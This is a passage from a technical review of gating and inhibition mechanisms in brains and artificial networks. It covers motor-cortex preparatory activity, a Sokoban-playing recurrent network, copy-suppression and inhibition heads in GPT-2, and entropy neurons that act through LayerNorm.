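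Lebedev argues that the null-space account contradicts some earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) reports evidence against the account from the region of monkey cortex that controls smooth eye movements, where firing during preparation predicted the movement that followed. Darlington and Lisberger suggest that the region's output is a gain on visual motion, not a movement command. If eye speed is gain × target speed, a high gain causes no movement while the target is still. On this view, the preparatory activity itself gates the visual signal coming from the eyes.

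Preparatory activity may also need an extra constraint to stay in the null space. In the model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, activity strayed slightly outside it early in preparation, enough to make the hand drift unless another gate blocked the output. Adding a penalty for premature movement prevented this. Real motor cortex might also contain a gate that blocks output. The recordings in *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* did not reveal inhibitory gate neurons, but could have missed a small or rare group.

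### The signal that starts the movement

Null directions explain how a plan can be held without being carried out, but not what starts the action. Inagaki, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement*, traced a signal that does this in mice. An object touched a mouse's whiskers in one of two places to indicate whether to lick left or right. After a 1.2-second delay, a short tone cued the mouse to lick. The researchers recorded 5,136 neurons in a part of motor cortex that mice need for planning and making these licks. Of these, 1,926 distinguished left from right during the delay and 2,641 did so after the cue. The pattern across neurons after the cue correlated only weakly with the pattern before it, and 177 neurons switched from preferring one side to preferring the other. If the plan were just a weak version of the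 movement command, the pattern would have stayed the same.

Inagaki and colleagues describe the change with three directions in activity space. The planning direction separates left from right during the delay, the command direction separates them after the cue, and the go direction separates activity before the cue from activity after it, regardless of which side the mouse will lick. The planning and command directions are at right angles because the researchers removed any overlap between them, so the low correlation is better evidence that the pattern changed. Activity began to change along the go direction 20 ms after the cue and along the command direction after 30 ms, and the movement began after 64 ms.

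The go signal travels from the midbrain to the cortex through the thalamus. The researchers imitated it by activating the midbrain neurons' connections in the thalamus with 5 or 10 ms pulses of light. The mice licked more often, and they licked in the planned direction. This was true even when the light reached only one side of the brain, whereas stimulating motor cortex on one side generally causes movement towards the opposite side. The midbrain signal therefore seems to carry no direction of its own and to release whichever movement the cortex has prepared.

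When the researchers silenced the cortical neurons that send the command towards the muscles, the mice stopped licking, but they licked in the correct direction once the silencing ended. When the researchers instead disrupted the midbrain neurons that carry the go signal during the tone, the mice behaved as if there had been no cue, and they licked less even after the disruption ended. The light used for this disruption excited 23 of 45 midbrain neurons and silenced 13, but both groups lost their response to the tone.

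These results come close to a two-by-two test. A plan produces no command without a go signal, and with one it produces a command in proportion to the plan's strength. On trials where the mouse ignored the tone, the plan was weak, and the go signal reached the cortex without producing a command. This is the pattern of an enabling gate, y = sg. The weak-plan trials are the least convincing evidence because the researchers did not set the plan's strength. Most of these trials came late in a session, when the mouse had drunk enough, and a sated mouse differs from a thirsty one in other ways too.

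The midbrain neurons may also act through other brain regions, and Inagaki and colleagues do not rule out a role for the basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex. These could release movements by disinhibition. Almani and colleagues explain that the output nuclei of the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus, so suppressing them allows the thalamus to excite the cortex. *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements* (Soh, Hervault and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit between the cortex and another part of the basal ganglia that can block particular movements and release them.

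### Artificial networks that prepare movements

Two artificial motor controllers have developed a similar separation between preparing and moving without being trained on brain recordings. In *See and Copy*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its state back to itself at each time step, to copy drawings of one or two straight lines with a simulated arm. An encoder turns each line into a vector, and a motor network with 1,024 units turns the vector into muscle commands. The vector for the second line arrives seven time steps before the arm finishes the first, so the motor network has to prepare the second movement while still making the first.

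Four directions in the network's activity accounted for 97.7% of the variance during preparation, and four others accounted for 96.7% during movement. The two sets were largely orthogonal, and the strongest of the movement directions was orthogonal to all four preparatory ones. One time step before the movement began, the researchers could decode the direction of the upcoming movement from the network with an average error of 0.129 radians, or about 7 degrees. The network did not learn when to start the movement. A separate scheduler provided a ramping signal at pre-set times, and the end of the ramp triggered the movement. The model is evidence that a network can learn to hold a plan before carrying it out, but it doesn't show how a network could produce the signal to start.

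Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, built a robot arm with artificial muscles. They trained its controller, which contains a recurrent layer of 512 units, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outcomes. The controller's activity fell into a preparatory phase and a movement phase, which the researchers had not built into the task. The strongest directions of activity in the two phases were close to 90 degrees apart. Most of the other angles between the two sets of directions ranged from 30 to 90 degrees, so the phases partly overlapped. More than half of the variance in each phase lay outside the directions of the other, and the researchers call the two "largely segregated, yet not strictly orthogonal".

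An angle near 90 degrees is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are within about 5 degrees of a right angle 95% of the time. Trained networks use far fewer directions than they have units, which makes accidental overlap more likely, but the variance measure is still more informative than a single angle.

The robot's controller also shows that a delay does not require a separate go signal. When the researchers approximated its dynamics with linear equations, activity during preparation flowed mostly along output-null directions and then turned gradually towards output-potent ones. They describe this as a redistribution of activity rather than a general increase in gain. If the network's own dynamics always produce this turn, the network delays the plan without gating it.

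### A transformer with two memory registers

A delay can also come from storing information until a later question requires it. Neuroscientists describe human working memory as having an input gate, which controls what enters memory and where, and an output gate, which controls what a person retrieves. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would learn something similar from a task psychologists use to study these gates.

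In the reference-back task, there are two registers that each hold one symbol. Each step gives an instruction, a register and a new symbol. The model has to report whether the new symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one, and if it is "ignore", the register stays as it was. Here is an example that starts with symbol 4 in register 0 and symbol 3 in register 1:

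| Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol in register | Correct answer | Registers afterwards (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 5 | 4 | Different | 5, 3 |
| Store | 1 | 3 | 3 | Same | 5, 3 |
| Ignore | 1 | 4 | 3 | Different | 5, 3 |
| Ignore | 0 | 5 | 5 | Same | 5, 3 |

The model's input never includes the registers' contents, so the model has to compute them from the sequence. The best shortcut the researchers tried reached 80% accuracy. Their transformer, which had two layers with two attention heads each and no MLP blocks, answered every test question correctly.

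An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each position it can read. In the first layer, the heads gather each step's instruction, register and symbol into one vector at the symbol's position, and 85.8% of their attention stays within the same step. In the second layer, 70.2% of attention goes to the step that last stored something in the relevant register. Steps marked "store" receive 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and steps marked "ignore" receive 0.4%.

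Traylor and colleagues identify the keys with the input gate and the queries with the output gate. To test this, they used path patching, replacing only the keys or only the queries in the second layer with those from a slightly different sequence. When they changed the relevant step from "store" to "ignore" in the keys alone, attention moved away from that step in every case. When they changed the register in the query, attention moved to the step that had last stored a symbol in the other register, and the model's answer changed to match. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored step.

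This is a gate by the definition used here, because the key changes how much a stored symbol affects the answer without changing the symbol. But almost any attention head whose weights depend on context would also qualify, so "selective attention" is a more informative description. The comparison with an input gate is particularly loose, because an input gate in working memory keeps an item out, whereas the transformer keeps every symbol and makes the ignored ones hard to find. The supposed input and output gates also act at the same moment, when the head multiplies query by key. Attention turned away from one step goes to another, so the head chooses between memories and doesn't hold back an answer.

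Training can also find other solutions. The researchers trained 20 more models with different random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and three of those quickly reached 100% on both patching tests. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99% on the task, but many failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. The models that failed may use a less reliable strategy, or they may do the same thing with different components, since the tests check for the mechanism only where the original model had it.

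### Stored moves in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters on the game. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one number per square of the board.

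The researchers trained a linear probe to read, for each square, the direction in which a box would later leave it. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe gave a different direction, the next action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the three alternative directions, and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. A probe for the player's moves was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time.

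Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that the plan can be read directly from the network's channels, without a probe. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", many of which represent a single direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. To test this, they erased what channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

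A stored move becomes an action in several steps. Channels for the player's moves copy the box plan, shifted by one square to where the player has to stand. Four other channels, one per direction, pick out the move on the player's current square. The player's position adds to these channels on that square, and planned moves in one direction subtract from the channels for the other three. The network then spreads the winning direction across the whole board, where the final layers read it. Editing the channels that pick out the next move changed the action in 98.9% of cases, so they are output carriers. The player's position is an enabling gate on the stored moves, because a "down" stored on a distant square doesn't become the next action until the player gets there.

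The network also has a blocking gate, which it needs when boxes must leave the same square in different directions at different times. Suppose that a box has to move right from a square, and a later one has to move down from it. A long-term channel, for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, holds "down", while a short-term channel holds "right". The active "right" keeps the short-term "down" channel switched off. It does this through a gate that is part of the network's design, which is a variant of the LSTM. A simplified formula for a channel's value is

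h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j),

where i is the new content, j is a gate between 0 and 1, o scales the result and μ is a constant. With μ = 0 and i = o = 1, a gate of j = 0.05 gives a value of 0.05, and j = 0.9 gives 0.72. While "right" is waiting, it pushes j down. Once the player has made that move, "right" disappears, j rises and "down" passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

The evidence for this transfer is partly observational, because it comes from measuring what each channel contributes to the gate, averaged over many squares. A related experiment supports it. In a level with two equally good routes, short-term channels for different directions normally suppress each other until only one route stays active. Removing the connections between the two channels involved left both routes active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a later plan can persist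 while an earlier one is in progress.

Negative values also remove plans that cannot work. The network builds a route by copying activity from square to square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When a route runs into a wall, the wall's square takes on a strongly negative value. The same connections that extended the route then carry the negative value back along it, which erases the route and lets an alternative emerge. In one level, the researchers forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

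They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned move had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also come from competition between directions. This inhibition is a poor example of a gate that withholds a plan, because the plan is not kept for later release.

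### Pacing to gain time

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it receives a small penalty for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues collected 13,702 of these cycles and found that most began within the first five steps of a level. They think the cycles give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

The network does seem to need the extra time to plan. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of moves it catches, was 51.1% at the start of a cycle and 68.1% at comparable moments outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points elsewhere. The faster rise could partly be because poor plans have more room to improve, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Making the network wait for six steps at the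 start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the network followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

Pacing doesn't require a component that holds actions back. The original network could only move up, down, left or right, so it couldn't stand still, and walking in a circle was a fairly harmless way to wait. The researchers also trained versions with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these networks used the action in place of pacing, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same. This suggests that pacing is a learned action whose form depends on its penalty.

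Something must still make the network pace when its plan is poor and push when its plan is good. It could be a gate that responds to how complete the plan is, but neither Sokoban paper reports finding one. A simpler possibility is that an unfinished plan contains no strong push near the player, so only harmless moves reach the output. Filling in a good plan would stop the pacing under both explanations, so it would not distinguish them. If changing one component made the network push boxes before its plan was finished, that would indicate a gate.

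## Attention heads that lower the score of a repeated word

Language models tend to predict words that have already appeared in a text, because such words are likely to appear again. Some attention heads counteract this by lowering those words' scores. Researchers first noticed these "negative heads" because they seemed to work against the right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and found two heads that lowered the score of the correct name, Mary. They speculated that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does something more specific.

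### Copy suppression in L10H7

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in the earlier layers predict a second "love". We can see this by applying the unembedding to the residual stream just before layer 10, as though the model ended there. L10H7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word and writes a vector that points against the unembedding column for "love". This lowers the logit for "love" and makes "war" more probable.

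McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps using only the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. In 95.72% of cases, the best-matching key came from the same token. The match was weaker when the query represented a token the model had read instead of one it was predicting. This suggests that the head wasn't simply matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

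To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its output only where it wrote against the word it was attending to, and only for the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared this with ablating the head's direct effect completely:

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(ablated head)

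D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the effect. For comparison, restricting only the output or only the attention also preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads, but L10H7 scored higher than any of them on the full test. When the effect was measured by the absolute change in prediction error, the share explained was only 45%.

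The researchers understand what the head writes better than what makes it attend. When they recomputed its attention using only the direction of the predicted word, they recovered 25% of its effect. This rose to 61% after they included related words (the head also lowers the score of "prison" after "prisons") and fitted a correction for each token. Some other part of the stream must also influence the head's attention, but they don't know what that part represents.

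L10H7 lowers the model's error on average, but it makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. It makes the prediction worse in the "Mary" example, where earlier heads copy "Mary" to the output and L10H7 then lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the input from those earlier heads with activations from sentences about unrelated names, L10H7 attended almost equally to the two names. The head therefore responds to the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. It also contributes to self-repair, because ablating the heads that copy a word removes what triggers L10H7 to suppress it.

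The same behaviour helps with this task in the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that both names already have high scores before the copy-suppression heads act. These heads then lower the score of the name that occurs most often, which is John, the wrong answer.

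Heads that lower a word's score also appear in other tasks. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) examined Llama 2 under instructions not to say the correct answer, and found a circuit of 35 components, 28 of them attention heads. The most important heads tended to lower the score of whichever token they attended to, but differed a lot in where they attended. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in the middle layers lowered the scores of words related to the negated one, such as "European" when the negated word was "Europe". It raised the scores of words that fit the negated meaning more strongly, so suppression is only a small part of how that model handles "not".

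### Inhibition heads change where later heads look

The S-Inhibition heads in the Mary and John task also lower the score of the repeated name, but they act before any head has copied a name to the output. GPT-2 small has four of them, in layers 7 and 8. Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information into the residual stream. The Name Mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to compute their queries, so they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

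Wang and colleagues showed this with path patching. They replaced only the inhibition heads' contribution to the Name Movers' queries, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The Name Movers' attention shifted towards the first "John", and the model's preference for "Mary" dropped. The inhibition heads send two signals, one identifying the name to avoid and one identifying its position. The position signal matters more, with a weight of 2.31 against 0.99 for the name signal in a regression reported in *MIB* (2025).

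Most of L10H7's effect on prediction error comes from what it writes directly to the logits, whereas the inhibition heads work by changing another head's attention. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that the inhibition heads influence the Name Movers but not the copy-suppression heads, so the two groups are fairly separate there too.

### Controlling inhibition through a narrow channel

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and every head can write to it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how a Name Mover picks out the inhibition signal from everything else. They started from a score for how much of what one head writes another head reads:

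score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix that determines what the first head writes, W₂ is the matrix the second head uses to match queries with keys, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, since heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

The signal became clear when the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the matrix W₁ into a sum of 64 components, each of which can write along only one line in the residual stream. In each inhibition head, one or two components had much higher scores than the rest. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), the highest-scoring component was five standard deviations above the average. These high-scoring components form a low-rank channel, meaning the heads pass information through very few of the stream's dimensions.

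Merullo and colleagues then edited the channels to check that the model uses them. They defined an inhibition score as the Name Mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Setting a single component to zero generally reduced this score by 7% to 14%, but removing head 7.3's component had little effect.

A stronger test replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along its channel and varied the vector's length and sign. Moving the vector one way along the channel made the Name Mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The inserted vector came from the head's weights and contained no information about the sentence, so the channel must carry a position. Components outside the channel and randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

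Patching a single direction can produce misleading effects, so the researchers also exchanged the channel's contents between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names and changed the model's choice in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from earlier work, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the purpose. The channel seems to carry most of the information that determines which name the model chooses, but exchanging its contents more often leaves the names about equally likely than reverses the choice.

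The same channels can select from longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. Setting three inhibition components to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers chose the values using the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows how well the channel can control the selection, not how well the model can work out the answer. With about ten or more objects, the regions of the channel that select each object became small and fragmented.

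### A model that has the heads but does not use them well

An inhibition head is useful only if it receives the right information. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes an example in GPT-2 medium. The model always preferred the correct name in the Mary and John task, using three inhibition heads and a negative head, 19.1, that lowers the score of the repeated name. The researchers then gave it a task about coloured objects. A typical question lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The model always chose one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

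About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks, but the inhibition heads and the negative head did not help with colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to a worked example earlier in the prompt, which gave the Name Movers no useful information about what to avoid. Patching in other activations for the inhibition heads even improved the logit difference slightly. The negative head placed most of its attention on the first token, so it had little effect.

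Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads whose attention they changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

This intervention also requires knowing the answer, so the improvement in accuracy is not very surprising. It is more informative that the Name Movers attended less to the wrong colours and that their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The connection from the inhibition heads to the Name Movers therefore works in a task with no names and no repeated answer.

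The researchers speculate that the model fails because the inhibition heads run before other heads have collected the information about which object the question refers to. If so, a larger model might do better simply because it has more layers.

### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that heads that copy a repeated name form before heads that suppress it in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. Accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7%, 29.3% and 36.3% respectively within the first 2,000 training steps, and later rose to nearly 100%. The 160M model's prediction error on ordinary text kept falling during this period. Accuracy also dipped in nine other training runs of that model, to an average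 low of 27.7%.

The dip reflects only the model's preference between the two names. At its lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name a probability of about 2.4% and the correct name about 1.2%. On nearly 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of 144 heads using one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.804. The larger models had smaller gains of 0.285 and 0.381. To check that the heads copy, they changed only the name information that the heads read at the first mention. The heads then supported the substituted name.

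Another possible cause was a bonus for names that occur twice. Dahiya and Blondin tested this with the same two-by-two interaction formula that can identify a gate. The two variables were whether the name appeared at the first position and whether it appeared at the second. The interaction was negative in all three models, so two mentions raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects.

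The head that does most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training was almost inactive during the dip. In the 160M model, it placed 0.9% of its attention on the second mention at the dip's lowest point, 84.9% a thousand steps later and 93.4% at the end of training. Copying the head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.849, which was 35.3% of the improvement that training produced. The same transplant produced 67.9% and 40.5% of the improvement in the larger models. The early head had yet to learn where to attend and what to write. Strengthening its output was not enough, since multiplying it by 16 left accuracy below 50%.

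Suppression is only part of the finished mechanism. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output in each fully trained model with its average:

| Model | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.790 | 1.131 | 77.7% |
| 410M | 3.093 | 1.337 | 90.0% |
| 1B | 3.226 | 1.634 | 99.3% |

The replacement removed 70% of the logit difference at 160M, 57% at 410M and 49% at 1B. The researchers chose these heads because they had the largest effects of any single head. Other components produce the rest of the difference, although some may contribute more than usual once the main suppressor is gone. These components include heads that promote the correct name. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of those heads along with the suppressor raised the share of the improvement recovered from 67.9% to 88.1%.

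Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs showed a similar order, but different heads did the suppressing. The study doesn't establish why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

### Gates and signal-dependent inhibitors

L10H7 lowers a word's score more when earlier layers predict that word more strongly, which can look like gating. Suppose that earlier layers add s to the logit of "love", and that the head subtracts a quarter of s:

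| State of the head | Logit at s = 0 | Logit at s = 4 | Effect of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Output held at −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Responding normally | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The signal adds 4 in both of the first two rows, where the head's output is fixed. It has a smaller effect when the head responds normally, but only because the head's output then changes with the signal. L10H7 is therefore a signal-dependent inhibitor, not a gate on the logit. This is only approximately true in the real model, because a later negative head reacts to what L10H7 writes. The negative head in GPT-2 medium and the suppressing heads in Pythia are in the same category because they also write directly against the repeated name.

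The inhibition heads are better described as gates, because they change a multiplier, the Name Mover's attention. A Name Mover's contribution to the "John" logit is roughly its attention to "John" times what it would contribute if it attended only there. If that full contribution is 10, the head adds 6 to the logit when its attention is 0.6 and only 1 when its attention is 0.1. The inhibition heads lower this attention, so they act as a blocking gate on the repeated name. Softmax shifts much of the lost attention to "Mary", so the same signal also increases the head's contribution to that name.

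The evidence for this is good but indirect. Editing the channel changes the Name Mover's attention, and the multiplication follows from how attention works. The two-by-two test by Kadu and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it held the Name Mover's output fixed. A better test would independently vary the inhibition channel and the name information that the Name Mover copies, let the Name Mover recompute its output, and record the logits for all four combinations.

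## Neurons that lower confidence without favouring any word

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of one particular word. Some neurons in the last layer of a language model, called entropy neurons, instead make the model less confident in whatever it is about to predict. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all tokens, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

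### Large weights that the unembedding barely reads

Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed these neurons in GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues (2024) rediscovered and named them. The neurons were puzzling because they write unusually long vectors into the residual stream but hardly seem to affect the output. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that ends up with large weights presumably does something useful.

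Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what that is. They looked for neurons with large output weights w and a low value of

LogitVar(w) = Var(u·w / (‖u‖ × ‖w‖)),

where the variance runs over the unembedding columns u of all tokens. A low value means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit. This has almost no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

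The explanation lies in the unembedding. In GPT-2 small it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so its output could depend on every direction of the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits it into 768 components, each of which measures activity along one direction and multiplies it by a number called a singular value. Stolfo and colleagues ranked these values from largest to smallest and found that they drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space, where activity has almost no direct effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this space, whereas a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length in 12 of 768 dimensions.

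It is not clear why training leaves these directions unread. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

### How normalisation turns length into confidence

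Preparatory activity in motor cortex can stay in output-null directions without causing movement, but in a transformer, activity in such directions still affects the logits through the final normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's values and divides by their standard deviation.

Let a be the part of the stream that the unembedding reads, and n the part in the null space, at right angles to a. Adding n leaves the unembedding's reading of a unchanged but increases the stream's length from ‖a‖ to √(‖a‖² + ‖n‖²). After normalisation, every logit is therefore multiplied by

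k = ‖a‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖n‖²).

If a has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4, the total length is 5 and k = 0.6. With three candidate words, this gives:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 5, 2.5, 0 | 91.8%, 7.5%, 0.6% | 0.30 |
| Neuron active | 3, 1.5, 0 | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% | 0.62 |

The ranking of the words stays the same, but the entropy doubles. The formula is slightly idealised because LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after the division, and that vector's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink.

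A neuron could also raise confidence this way. If the null space already contains some activity, writing in the opposite direction shortens the stream and makes every logit larger.

### Measuring the effect that bypasses normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's prediction error. They did this once with LayerNorm working normally, which gives the total effect, and once with its divisor held at the original value, which gives the direct effect. In the example above, removing the neuron with the divisor fixed would leave the logits at 3, 1.5 and 0, so the direct effect would be zero.

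The test used 25,600 tokens of web text, with six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from GPT-2 small. The total effect was much larger than the direct effect for the entropy neurons, but the two did not differ significantly for the random neurons. The fraction 1 − direct/total, which estimates how much of the effect depends on normalisation, was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Entropy neurons in those two models therefore seem to have substantial direct effects too. The fraction is a rough measure, because it uses absolute changes and would be misleading if the two effects partly cancelled.

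Direct logit attribution misses all of this, because it also holds the divisor fixed. It would give the neuron in the example a score of zero, although the neuron lowers the top word's probability by 13 percentage points.

The same problem affects ordinary components to a lesser degree. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and recomputed LayerNorm's divisor. On average, the resulting change in the correct token's logit differed from the head's attribution score by 49% of the typical change. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

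### What happens when LayerNorm is removed

Baroni and colleagues made versions of GPT-2 in which the divisor in each LayerNorm is a constant. They replaced the divisors one at a time while continuing to train the model. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, with only a small increase in prediction error on most text. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in these versions.

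In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed, and they still wrote mainly into the null space. Replacing all three with their averages lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% and changed its prediction error by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same replacement changed neither entropy nor prediction error. In a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, the neurons had a weaker effect than in the original. The indirect effect has to disappear when the divisor is constant, so the useful finding is that no direct effect remained.

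The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. GPT-2 medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Ablating the three neurons lowers entropy by about 3%, so their loss can't explain the 12% fall. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but their prediction errors still differed by about 0.06.

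Extra training may also cause some of the overconfidence. GPT-2 XL had an entropy of 2.396 originally, 2.358 after extra training with LayerNorm and 2.381 after extra training without it, so here the control model, which kept LayerNorm, was the most confident. GPT-2 XL's top three entropy neurons also affected confidence in the opposite direction from those in the smaller models.

### Hedging on repeated text

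One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small is 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378). Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average to measure the effect of activations above the average. These higher activations slightly increased the error when the model's prediction was right, and prevented very large errors when the model was confidently wrong. For example, after the fragment "Mes", the model confidently and wrongly predicts "otherapy", and the neuron reduces the resulting error. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaves the same way.

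Repeated text is useful for studying this hedging. When a passage repeats, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that came after it. The model then becomes very confident, which is risky because the repetition may break off. For example, after "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." might introduce somebody else.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average from the first half lowered the entropy by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text in which a six-token phrase recurred. Capping two other neurons had a slight opposite effect. Another neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly on the first few repeated tokens, when the repetition is least certain to continue.

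The researchers then inactivated induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Doing this to one head in layer 5 reduced the activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repetition reduced the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, whichever word comes next. Adding that signal during the first half of the passage had little effect, so the signal isn't sufficient on its own. It probably also reaches the neuron through other components, since the head's direct contribution to the neuron's activation is often negative.

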